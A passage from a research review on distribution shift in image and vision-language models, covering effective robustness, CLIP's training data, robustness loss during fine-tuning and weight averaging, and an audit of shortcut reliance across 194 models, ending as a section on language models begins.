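To find out why the larger networks did better, Djolonga and colleagues pasted 614 cut-out objects onto 867 backgrounds and varied each object's position, size and rotation. Networks usually do best on large, upright objects in the middle of the picture. Accuracy varied less with position, size and rotation when networks were pretrained on more data, and it also varied less in the larger network. This is consistent with the gains on ObjectNet, which contains unusual scenes.

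It is tempting to conclude that size gives a model effective robustness, or OOD accuracy above the line. That doesn't follow, because the gap also shrinks as a model moves up the line. Andreassen and colleagues fitted the line for ImageNet-V2 as

logit(ImageNet-V2 accuracy) = 0.9225 · logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896

A model that stays on this line as it improves from 80% to 84% on ImageNet also improves from about 69% to 74% on ImageNet-V2, without any effective robustness. Djolonga and colleagues also examined 39 existing models and found that most robustness scores added little information about a model beyond its ImageNet accuracy. Their experiments are good evidence that scale raises OOD accuracy, but much weaker evidence that it raises effective robustness.

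### A better pretrained model beats a better algorithm

Researchers have invented many training algorithms to improve OOD accuracy and mostly tested them on a pretrained ResNet-50. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection...*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) studied how much changing the pretrained model would help. They fine-tuned 100 pretrained models with between 3 million and 600 million parameters, which used over 120,000 GPU hours.

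Their main tests each contain the same classes of object in several styles or from several sources. DomainNet, for example, shows 345 classes in photographs, paintings, clip art, sketches, quick doodles and infographics. The researchers trained on all but one style or source and tested on the one left out, which for DomainNet was clip art. The table compares the OOD accuracy, in percent, of their best models with earlier results for ResNet-50.

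| Dataset | ResNet-50, ordinary training | ResNet-50, best special algorithm | Best pretrained model, ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 88.1 | 89.1 | 96.7 |
| OfficeHome | 62.7 | 64.7 | 87.4 |
| DomainNet | 58.4 | 59.5 | 77.8 |
| VLCS | 76.4 | 77.5 | 82.2 |

The special algorithms add one or two points over ordinary training, while a better pretrained model adds 5 to 23 points over the best special algorithm.

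This comparison does not isolate the effect of size, though, because the best model differs from ResNet-50 in design and pretraining data as well. It is a vision transformer, which reads an image as a series of patches, and it was pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The rest of the study separates these factors somewhat better. In almost all the families of models, OOD error fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each doubling in size removed about the same number of points of error. Models of the same design also did better with a larger pretraining dataset.

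Larger models were also better calibrated under shift, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. To measure this, the researchers sorted predictions into bins by confidence and calculated

expected calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) · |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

If a model is 90% confident in a group of predictions and gets 70% of them right, that group adds 20 percentage points, multiplied by its share of all predictions, to the calibration error. Calibration matters for a system that passes doubtful cases to a person, because an overconfident model will pass on too few.

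Some models did worse on the new tasks than their ImageNet accuracy suggested. EfficientNets, whose designers used an automated search for high validation accuracy, fell below the trend of the other models. Some newer training recipes raise ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by more than five points, yet networks trained with them often scored lower on the new tasks than the original versions. Naganuma and colleagues suspect that these models overfit to ImageNet. Tests on shifted versions of ImageNet, such as ImageNet-A, would not have revealed the problem, because the models followed the usual trend there.

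### Size with the training data held fixed

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) compare model sizes more cleanly in *CNS-Bench*. They used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes and gradually change them. For each class and type of change, they trained a small add-on to the generator and turned up its strength, so that light snow became heavy snow or a photograph became more and more like a cartoon. The benchmark covers eight styles and six kinds of weather and contains about 192,000 images.

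The models they tested included five sizes of DeiT-3, a vision transformer, all trained only on ImageNet. The last column below gives relative corruption error, the score Hendrycks and Dietterich used for ImageNet-C. AlexNet scores 1, and lower is better.

| DeiT-3 model | Accuracy without shift | Accuracy at the strongest shift | Relative corruption error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 92% | 77% | 0.747 |
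| Medium | 92% | 78% | 0.758 |
| Base | 91% | 79% | 0.610 |
| Large | 91% | 80% | 0.574 |
| Huge | 92% | 81% | 0.582 |

Size helps modestly here. The huge model is four points more accurate than the small one at the strongest shift, and most of the improvement in relative corruption error occurs between the medium and base models.

Dünkel and colleagues attribute the improvement to higher ID accuracy rather than to the extra parameters. They calculated the partial correlation between model size and OOD accuracy, which measures how the two are related after accounting for ID accuracy. For DeiT-3 it was −0.358, so at equal ID accuracy the larger models tended to do slightly worse under shift. This agrees with Miller and colleagues' finding that size moves a model along the line. But the DeiT-3 family has only five models, too few for the partial correlation to establish this explanation. The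 explanation also fits poorly with the table, where accuracy without shift barely changes while accuracy at the strongest shift rises steadily.

Size helped the older ResNets even less. ResNet-18 scored 72% at the strongest shift, and the much deeper ResNet-152 scored 73%. ResNet-152 had a much lower relative corruption error (0.790 against 0.954), but partly because it was slightly less accurate on unshifted pictures. Its total corruption error, which counts all mistakes, was slightly higher (0.498 against 0.493).

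Training made a bigger difference than size. At the strongest shift, an ordinary base-size vision transformer scored 69%, while a DeiT-3 model of the same size, trained on the same ImageNet pictures with a more modern recipe, scored 79%. Going from the smallest DeiT-3 to the largest gained four points. Pretraining the ordinary transformer on ImageNet-21k raised its score to 75%. MoCo v3, which first learns from ImageNet pictures without their labels, also reached 79%.

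### CLIP's robustness came from its training data

The most striking case of effective robustness is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. CLIP has an image network and a text network, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. A contrastive loss trains the networks to give an image and its own caption similar numbers, and an image and other captions different ones. To classify an image zero-shot, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match.

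Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy when tested on ImageNet-V2 instead of ImageNet. CLIP loses about 6, and on several other shifted test sets it also scores well above the trend that relates standard models' accuracy there to their ImageNet accuracy. No earlier training technique had put a model well above this trend on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. OpenAI's researchers had already found that the size and design of the network did not affect CLIP's robustness, so size does not explain the difference.

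In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five other possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the amount of training data, the kind of data, learning from language, the use of phrases at test time, and the contrastive loss. Tests by Taori, Miller and their colleagues had already ruled out the amount of data, because changing it only moves a model along the line.

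To test the effect of language, the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures that came from the photo website Flickr. They trained one network on these pictures with the text, as CLIP does, and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. Both had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Giving the first network the text half of OpenAI's trained model raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

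The researchers also tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness with almost no language, using YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr images with captions. A CLIP model trained on all of it scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted sets. For comparison, they trained another network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on ordinary labels, which they made by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. Only 11% of the images had a usable match, but this network still scored 35.7% and 18.8%. Its effective robustness was similar to the CLIP model's, and both were above the line for models trained on ImageNet.

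The remaining two possible causes, the contrastive loss and the phrases used at test time, explained the robustness no better. Networks trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness. Changing the phrases at test time sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing random guesses into a model's predictions has the same effect, because random guesses are equally accurate on the original and shifted test sets.

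The remaining explanation is the kind of data, and the YFCC experiment supports it directly, since similar methods gave more robust models on YFCC than on ImageNet. Language helped only indirectly, by making it possible to train on a huge variety of unlabeled pictures. However, the YFCC models were much less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP, so applying this explanation to CLIP means assuming that the same cause operates at a larger scale. The experiments also compare whole datasets, so they don't establish which property of the data matters, though Fang and colleagues call it diversity.

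### Web-scale data already contain many of the "shifted" images

Diverse training data could help because the model learns more general features from it, or because the data already contains the kinds of images in the test. In the second case, sketches would not be OOD for CLIP.

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues studied LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web. They labeled 19,000 images by hand and trained classifiers to tell natural images, mostly photographs, from what they call renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. At least 7.9% of the roughly 200 million LAION images they examined were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

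They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images each. The scores below are accuracies on test sets from which they had removed any images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

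CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none, although it remained as good as the other models on natural images. The model trained on natural images stayed at around 40% of the ordinary model's accuracy on most rendition tests as its training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. Natural images still helped with renditions, since a model that had seen more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

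This explains much of CLIP's robustness to sketches and art, but not all of its robustness to distribution shift. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs, the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Those shifts are subtler than a change from photographs to drawings, and the model still sees such variation in training after a whole style is filtered out.

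Near-copies of the test images in the training data might account for some of the remaining robustness. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) removed test images that overlapped with pretraining data, and CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 fell, but the remaining images may be harder. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had earlier tested this more directly by removing images very similar to the test sets from the training data, and CLIP still generalized well.

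Naganuma and colleagues left CLIP out of their main comparison of 100 models because of this overlap. The same doubt applies to any model with web-scale pretraining. Such a model's high score on sketches is useful to someone who wants to classify sketches, but it is weak evidence of how the model will handle a style that is rare on the web. These experiments also don't use test sets that deliberately break a shortcut, as a later audit of 194 vision-language models does.

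### Effective robustness fades during fine-tuning

CLIP's 6-point drop was measured zero-shot, but many users fine-tune a pretrained model on their own data before deploying it. Andreassen and colleagues measured how effective robustness changes during fine-tuning. They took networks that Google had pretrained on JFT, its internal collection of 300 million images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet, and tested them after each pass through the data. They did the same with networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

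In both cases effective robustness rose at first, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. Networks trained from random weights never had significant effective robustness. Networks with larger and more varied pretraining data reached higher peaks. Larger networks did too, so model size does seem to contribute to effective robustness here. But these peaks are of limited use to someone who wants the accuracy reached at the end of fine-tuning.

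In these experiments, both ID and OOD accuracy kept rising while effective robustness disappeared, because OOD accuracy rose less than the line predicted from the gain in ID accuracy. So the finished network was still the better one to use on the shifted data.

At their peak, the pretrained networks differed from ordinary models in which images they got right. All the ordinary models in the comparison misclassified the same set of images, about 4.8% of ImageNet's test set. The best pretrained network classified 237 of these images correctly, or 10%. The researchers looked through all 237 and could not see what they had in common.

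They also tried, without success, to preserve effective robustness during fine-tuning. Thinking the network might be forgetting its pretraining, they mixed ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Without these pictures, a ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With them, it fell only to 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness. Training on harder examples raised effective robustness but lowered final accuracy.

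### Models with the most pretraining data can forget the most

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, found a more serious problem, in which OOD accuracy itself collapsed. They used eight shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons, damaged pictures and ObjectNet. For each of the eight, they fine-tuned a model on that set and measured how its accuracy on the other seven changed. All the models had already been trained on ordinary ImageNet.

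The table shows results for one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with different pretraining data. AugReg combines extra image alterations with other measures against overfitting. The before and after accuracies are averages calculated from the published scores.

| Pretraining data | OOD accuracy before | OOD accuracy after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, with AugReg | 41.8% | 43.1% | +1.3 |
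| ImageNet-21k | 48.9% | 48.8% | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-21k, with AugReg | 56.6% | 51.1% | −5.5 |
| OpenAI's 400 million images | 60.6% | 22.6% | −38.0 |
| LAION-2B (2 billion images) | 60.4% | 22.3% | −38.1 |

The two models with the most pretraining data start with the highest scores but finish far below the model trained only on ImageNet. Their higher starting scores left more room for a decline, but this cannot fully explain their losses, because the AugReg model with ImageNet-21k pretraining started only about four points lower and lost a seventh as much.

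The two worst results both come from CLIP models, so the cause could be the training method rather than the amount of data. Hwang and colleagues tested this by comparing CLIP models of one size, ViT-B/32, trained on different amounts of LAION data. The models had similar OOD accuracy before fine-tuning. After it, the model trained on 100 million images had lost 7.3 points, the one trained on 400 million had lost 23.8, and the one trained on 2 billion had lost 33.0. This suggests that the amount of pretraining data is the cause, although nobody yet knows the mechanism.

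Model size had no consistent effect. Among vision transformers with ImageNet-21k pretraining and AugReg, the small, base and large versions lost 2.3, 5.5 and 2.1 points.

The losses depend heavily on how much data the fine-tuning uses. When the researchers fine-tuned the LAION-2B model on small parts of ImageNet's training set, its accuracy fell sharply, both on the shifted sets and on ImageNet itself. The model had lost much of its earlier ability, not only its robustness to shifted data. Fine-tuning on the ordinary photographs in ImageNet's validation set caused a similar collapse, so unusual drawing styles were not the cause. A much smaller learning rate did not prevent the collapse, so the advice of Yu and colleagues to use small learning rates may not be enough for these models.

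These results are a reason not to assume that a CLIP model keeps its zero-shot robustness after every weight is fine-tuned on a small dataset. They don't mean that large pretraining datasets are bad in general.

### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

One remedy is to keep part of the original model. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced a method, known as WiSE-FT, that does this by averaging weights:

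1. Save a copy of the pretrained model's weights, θ₀.
2. Fine-tune the model in the usual way, which gives new weights θ₁.
3. Choose a number α between 0 and 1, and combine each pair of corresponding weights: θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁.
4. Use the single model with the combined weights θ.

If a weight was 0.8 before fine-tuning and 0.2 afterwards, an α of 0.5 sets it to 0.5. An α of 0 gives the original model, and an α of 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The combined model is no larger or slower than either.

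It is not obvious that this should work, since a network whose weights lie halfway between those of two good networks could easily be useless. The simplest case is fine-tuning that changes only the last layer. The last layer multiplies the features g(x) that the rest of the network extracts from an image x by a table of weights W, so

g(x) · [(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α) · g(x)W₀ + α · g(x)W₁

When fine-tuning changes only the final layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs of the old and new classifiers. This no longer holds when fine-tuning changes the deeper layers too, but in practice accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights, probably because the fine-tuned weights started as a copy of the original ones.

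The method has since spread to language models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) aimed to combine the varied answers a model gives early in fine-tuning with the higher accuracy it reaches later.

Hwang and colleagues tested weight averaging and several alternatives on their benchmark. The figures are average changes in OOD accuracy, in percentage points, for the same ViT-B/16 models as before.

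| Method | ImageNet-21k, with AugReg | LAION-2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −5.5 | −38.1 |
| Weight averaging (WiSE-FT) | +1.7 | −21.6 |
| Penalty for changing important weights (EWC) | +0.6 | −12.5 |
| Training only the last layer | −0.3 | −2.0 |

Weight averaging turns a loss into a small gain for the model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but it recovers only 16.5 of the 38.1 points lost by the LAION-2B model, leaving a loss of 21.6 points. Training only the last layer preserves far more of the LAION-2B model's OOD accuracy, but it tends to do worse on the new task because most of the network cannot adapt. Weight averaging also works best with a well-chosen α, which users have to guess if they have no shifted data to test on.

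## An audit of 194 vision-language models for reliance on shortcuts

Larger image models usually do better on sketches, snow and unusual photographs, but few of those tests include a known shortcut that leads to the wrong answer. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports such a test, with two misleading cues, on 194 public vision-language models, which match pictures with text as CLIP does. The larger models were clearly better at ordinary image recognition but hardly better on this test. The paper also reports that enlarging a model lowered its score on the test on average. Its figures are good evidence that size does not reliably help on the test, but weak evidence that it hurts.

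The models belong to 16 families and have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. Their 24 training datasets range from 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. All the tests were zero-shot.

### Blond men, and pickup trucks in alleys

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task is to say whether the person is blond. The shortcut is gender, because the collection contains many more blond women than blond men. In a photograph of a blond man, the hair is evidence for "blond" but the gender cue suggests "not blond". Hair color and gender define four groups, and models usually do worst on blond men.

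Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the other test, UrbanCars, by pasting cut-out cars and other objects onto backgrounds. A model must classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan, or "country", such as a pickup truck. For example, a picture might show a pickup truck in an alley beside a fire hydrant. The right answer is "country", but both the background and the object suggest "urban". The two types each of car, background and object combine into eight groups, which are equally large in the test set.

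UrbanCars also has a training set, in which the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time. Both cues are misleading in only 0.25% of the training pictures. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures reached 97.6% accuracy on the same mix of cues, and that its accuracy fell by 69.2 points when both cues were misleading.

The 194 models in the audit were not trained on that set. If they rely on the background, they must have learned the association in pretraining, perhaps because web pictures of pickup trucks show fields more often than alleys.

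### The benefit of size shrinks from test to test

Sarridis and colleagues first calculated rank correlations, which compare the models' ranking by size with their ranking by score. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The scores for CelebA and UrbanCars are worst-group accuracies.

| | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
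| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Model size predicts ImageNet accuracy better than the amount of training data does, but it barely predicts UrbanCars scores, which correlate moderately with the amount of training data. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor predictor of UrbanCars scores, with a correlation of 0.27. Three models score between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet, but 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

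These correlations mix the effect of size with other differences between the models, since larger models are often newer and trained on better data. Sarridis and colleagues therefore picked out 11 series in which the models differ only in size and share the same family, training data, image resolution and patch size (the size of the squares into which a vision transformer cuts a picture). They made 26 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model within these series.

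| | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average change with size, in points | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |
| Comparisons in which the larger model did better | 25 | 10 | 12 |
| Comparisons in which it did worse | 1 | 16 | 13 |

On CelebA, the correlation with size is clearly positive, but the matched comparisons show no gain. One likely reason is that the matched series contain no very small models. Six of the 11 start with a "large" or "huge" network, and nearly all the models in them already score around 80% or more on CelebA. The correlation across all 194 models also reflects the difference between weak models and decent ones.

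### No reliable benefit, but no clear harm

Results vary widely around the average of −4.2. One matched series consists of three sizes of SigLIP2, a family of models from Google, at a resolution of 384 pixels. From smallest to largest, their UrbanCars scores are 78.4%, 38.4% and 73.6%, while their ImageNet accuracy rises steadily from 80.7% to 85.0%. Comparing only the two smaller models would suggest that increasing size greatly lowers the UrbanCars score, while comparing only the two larger ones would suggest the opposite.

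Could such swings come from a small test set? The supplement to the UrbanCars paper gives the size of the test set as 500 images, which does not divide evenly into eight groups. It must mean 500 per type of car, or 125 per group, because the audit's scores for single models are all multiples of 0.8%, which is one image in 125. (A few scores in the matched series fall between these steps, as they would if they were averages of two or three models.)

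The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 60% on 125 images has a standard error of 4.4 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of at most about 6 points, and probably less, since both models are tested on the same images. So a change of 5 points between two models means little, but a fall of 40 points is far too large to be due to chance in the selection of test images.

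The small groups lower every score a little, because the lowest of eight group accuracies is usually low partly by chance. A model that guessed by coin flip would average 50% in each group, but its worst-group accuracy would be about 44%. The scores of 38.4% and 31.2% are below that, so these models are systematically wrong about at least one group.

The larger uncertainty comes from how much the models differ. The 26 changes on UrbanCars have a standard deviation of 24 points. They are not independent, because they include every possible pair within each series. The 38.4% model in the SigLIP2 series, for example, appears in two comparisons. If the changes were independent, their average would have a standard error of 4.8 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −14 to +6.

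A simpler calculation from the same published scores takes one change per series, from the smallest model to the largest. The average change is −10.8 points, with an interval from about −23 to +2. Four series rise, six fall and one does not change. This looks more like harm, but five of the six falls are in the SigLIP and SigLIP2 series, all of which decline, by 19.5 points on average. Of the six series of CLIP and CLIPA (a variant of CLIP), four rise by 6 to 8 points, one does not change and one falls by 45.6.

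Larger SigLIP models may well do worse on this test. But the five series share a dataset and have closely related designs, so they are closer to one or two independent pieces of evidence than to five. The audit also usually has only one trained model for each size and setting, so it cannot separate the effect of size from random variation between training runs. For vision-language models in general, the comparisons show no reliable benefit from larger size and do not settle whether it does any harm.

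### A low score need not mean reliance on a shortcut

A model can also get a low worst-group accuracy without using the context around the car. Suppose a model ignores the context but tends to answer "urban" when it is unsure. It might get 95% of the urban cars and 45% of the country cars right, whatever surrounds them. Its worst-group accuracy would be 45%, the same as for a model misled by alleys and fire hydrants.

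The wording of the test makes this a real possibility. In the zero-shot test, a model compares each picture with phrases such as "a photo of a sedan car". The words for urban cars are "compact", "sports" and "sedan", and those for country cars are "truck", "jeep" and "pickup". But judging by the list of cars in the supplement, more than half of the country car models are vans or SUVs of makes other than Jeep. A model shown a minivan has to choose among phrases that do not describe it, and a small difference in how it processes the word "compact" could change its answers for a whole group.

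Sarridis and colleagues repeated the tests with the 80 sentence templates commonly used for ImageNet. The correlation between UrbanCars accuracy and model size rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation between accuracy and the amount of data rose from 0.41 to 0.49. The overall pattern is the same, and 0.19 is still weak, but with 194 models it is too large to attribute to chance. Calling size "irrelevant" to this test, as the paper does, is therefore an exaggeration.

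Li, Evtimov and colleagues had already found that worst-group accuracy is too coarse a measure when there are two shortcuts, because it mostly reflects the groups where both cues mislead. They preferred to report how much accuracy falls when only the background misleads, when only the object does, and when both do. Those drops would also help separate reliance on context from a general preference for one answer, but the audit does not report them for individual models.

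### Larger models may make better use of context

As a partial substitute, Sarridis and colleagues split the UrbanCars pictures by which cues were misleading and calculated the correlations separately for each group.

| Misleading cues | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Object | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

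They conclude that larger models are better at exploiting context. This helps them classify more pictures correctly when the context matches the car, such as an urban car in a street next to a traffic light. When the context is misleading, using it causes errors that cancel much of what larger models gain from recognizing cars better.

That reading is plausible, but correlations cannot prove it. All four correlations with size are positive, so larger models tend to do slightly better even where both cues mislead. If greater use of context were the dominant effect, the correlation in that case should be negative. To settle the matter, one could change the background behind the same car, count how often a model's answer changes, and repeat this for models of different sizes.

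The table also complicates the paper's main theme, that size matters less as the number of shortcuts grows. A misleading background hardly lowers the correlation with size (from 0.52 to 0.49), while a misleading object halves it. The kind of cue seems to matter at least as much as the number. CelebA, which consists of real portraits, also differs in many other ways from UrbanCars, which consists of small cars pasted into scenes. Because the audit has only one test for each number of shortcuts, it cannot show which difference is responsible.

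### What the training data contribute

Sarridis and colleagues recommend prioritizing training data over model size, which fits the earlier finding that CLIP's robustness came from its data. Their most striking result concerns curation, the selection of better pictures and captions from a large pool. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, which has about 2 billion curated pictures, average 78.7% on UrbanCars. Those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which is slightly larger and unfiltered, average 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues describe this 25-point gap as "attributable to curation alone".

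That is too strong, because the DFNDR-2B models seem to be mostly from the MobileCLIP2 family, which differs from the CommonCrawl models in design and also learned from larger teacher models. Comparisons with fewer such differences give mixed results.

| Dataset | Selection | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DataComp-1B | Filtered | 77.3 | 81.1 | 62.0 |
| CommonPool-1B | None | 54.0 | 52.7 | 62.0 |
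| MetaCLIP-400M | Curated | 69.1 | 74.7 | 47.5 |
| LAION-400M | Loose filter | 67.4 | 79.0 | 60.3 |

DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B come from the same project and are equally large, but DataComp-1B was filtered to keep only pictures that fit their captions well. Models trained on DataComp-1B average much higher scores on ImageNet and CelebA, but the same score on UrbanCars. Among the datasets of 400 million pictures, the more carefully curated one has the lower UrbanCars average. The models trained on each dataset also vary in other ways, so these averages do not isolate the effect of curation. They do show that curating a dataset for general accuracy does not necessarily protect against this pair of shortcuts.

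The evidence that the amount of data matters is somewhat better, because the correlation is similar in all four parts of UrbanCars and persists after the change of wording. But part of the correlation comes from the contrast with very poor models, since those trained on only 13 million unfiltered pictures score 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% on UrbanCars. An improvement from almost no competence to some competence does not show that more data makes a good model more robust.

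Smaller patches, which capture finer detail, also seem to help. Across seven matched pairs, models with 32-pixel patches scored 6.8 points lower on UrbanCars than models with 16-pixel patches, and did worse in six of the seven. On CelebA, where a face fills the picture, patch size made no clear difference.

### Other tests of CLIP are kinder to size

Several studies have found that larger CLIP models rely less on shortcuts. Wang, Lin and Chen (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs*, tested CLIP on real photographs of animals with usual and unusual backgrounds. Accuracy fell notably on the unusual ones, but more parameters and better pretraining data both reduced the drop.

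*From What to How* (2025) tested how well CLIP separates pictures of a class from pictures that only contain something associated with it. Larger versions were consistently better. The study measured AUROC, which depends only on how a model ranks the pictures, so a general preference for one answer does not affect the result. Such a preference can affect results on UrbanCars, which may partly explain why the two studies disagree.

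Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and that models learn to use such watermarks as a shortcut for recognizing cartons. Every model the researchers tested had this problem. When they put a watermark on every test picture, ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, a large CLIP model lost 4.9, and a still larger one, trained on more data, lost 3.6. But the watermark raised the two CLIP models' accuracy on actual cartons by 12 and 16 points respectively, so the larger one did not rely less on the shortcut by every measure. The researchers also found watermarked cartons in LAION, the web data used to train both CLIP models.

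The audit includes no proprietary models and none above 3.6 billion parameters. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models that answer questions about pictures for reliance on 124 shortcuts, and found that even the best models often relied on them. So larger models still had the problem in 2025, although this result doesn't show whether they relied on shortcuts less than smaller models did.

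### The earlier dispute about overparameterized classifiers

Before anyone audited vision-language models, researchers argued about how model size affects reliance on shortcuts in ordinary classifiers trained on a dataset that contains the shortcut. An overparameterized model has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example perfectly.

 

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that overparameterized models could do much worse than smaller ones on the group with the highest error. They trained networks of different widths on CelebA and gave the rare groups extra weight, a common remedy for shortcuts. The narrowest network got 25.6% of its worst group wrong. The widest networks fitted every training picture and had better average accuracy, but got more than 60% of their worst group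 wrong.

Their explanation is that training favors the solution that needs the least memorizing. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 training pictures follow the shortcut and 100 contradict it. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorize only the 100 exceptions, while one that uses the real feature, which is harder to detect, might misjudge 20% of all the pictures and have to memorize 200. A large model has enough capacity to memorize the 100 exceptions, so it can rely on the shortcut.

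Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model, where memorizing shows up as larger weights w. If n is the number of training examples, m the number that contradict the shortcut, and a, b and c are positive constants, then under certain conditions

with the shortcut: ‖w‖² ≤ a + b·m for some solution

with the real feature: ‖w‖² ≥ c·n for every solution

Training ends at the solution with the smallest weights, so the model relies on the shortcut when m is much smaller than n. Giving the rare examples extra weight makes no difference once the model fits all of them, but discarding common examples does. In the invented example, if 100 pictures of each kind are kept, a model using the shortcut has to memorize 100 pictures, while one using the real feature has to memorize only 40. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data misclassified only 15.1% of its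 worst group, and larger models did better on such balanced data.

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) replied that larger models do no harm in ordinary training, which gives rare groups no extra weight. On Waterbirds, which shows birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, moving from a pretrained ResNet-18 to a pretrained ResNet-152 cut worst-group error by about 18%. Larger pretrained models also did better on MultiNLI, where the shortcut is a negation such as "not". Size made little difference on CelebA, and it neither helped nor hurt networks trained from scratch.

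The two results are compatible, since Sagawa and colleagues had also found that without the extra weight, the worst group did badly at every size. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) later confirmed that the training procedure matters a lot. Larger pretrained models generally helped the worst group, but only if the classes were suitably balanced. On CelebA, models overfitted when they were shown the rarer class more often, and discarding examples of the common class worked better. On Waterbirds, discarding examples did harm because it removed many of the few land birds photographed over water.

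### Larger classifiers trained from scratch gained little

In a more recent test, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared generative classifiers with ordinary ones. An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of a label given a picture, and can stop learning once a shortcut gives the right answers. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the whole picture given a label, and picks the label with the highest p(x | y) · p(y). On Waterbirds, it therefore has to model the bird as well as the water. Its worst-group accuracy on that dataset was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary classifier.

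The generative model had 395 million parameters and the ordinary ResNet-50 only 26 million, so the researchers checked whether size explained the difference in results. They trained ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 from scratch with a range of settings. The larger networks did no better on Waterbirds or on the tissue slides of Camelyon17. On the satellite images of FMoW, ResNet-101 did better than ResNet-50, but ResNet-152 did not improve on ResNet-101.

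This agrees with what Pham and colleagues found for networks without pretraining. It does not fully rule out size as an explanation for the image results, because even ResNet-152 is several times smaller than the generative model. A test on online comments is more convincing because Li, Kumar and Pathak used the same architecture and number of parameters for both methods. The generative classifier scored 61.4% on the worst group, against 35.7% for the other, although its accuracy on familiar data was lower (79.8% against 91.4%).

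Enlarging the generative classifiers helped considerably on FMoW and the online comments. On Camelyon17, however, a model 5.5 times as large did worse on images from the unfamiliar hospital, probably because it overfitted the limited training data.

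## Large language models: which gaps close with size and which do not

Larger language models usually do better on unfamiliar text, but their performance improves faster on some kinds of text than on others. In two studies from 2025, gaps between academic subjects closed as models grew, but some gaps between regional varieties of English widened slightly. The two studies also found that the relationship between performance on one kind of data and performance on another depended far more on the choice of pretraining text than on model size. Results from 2026 are mixed, partly because they measure different things.

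### What counts as shifted data

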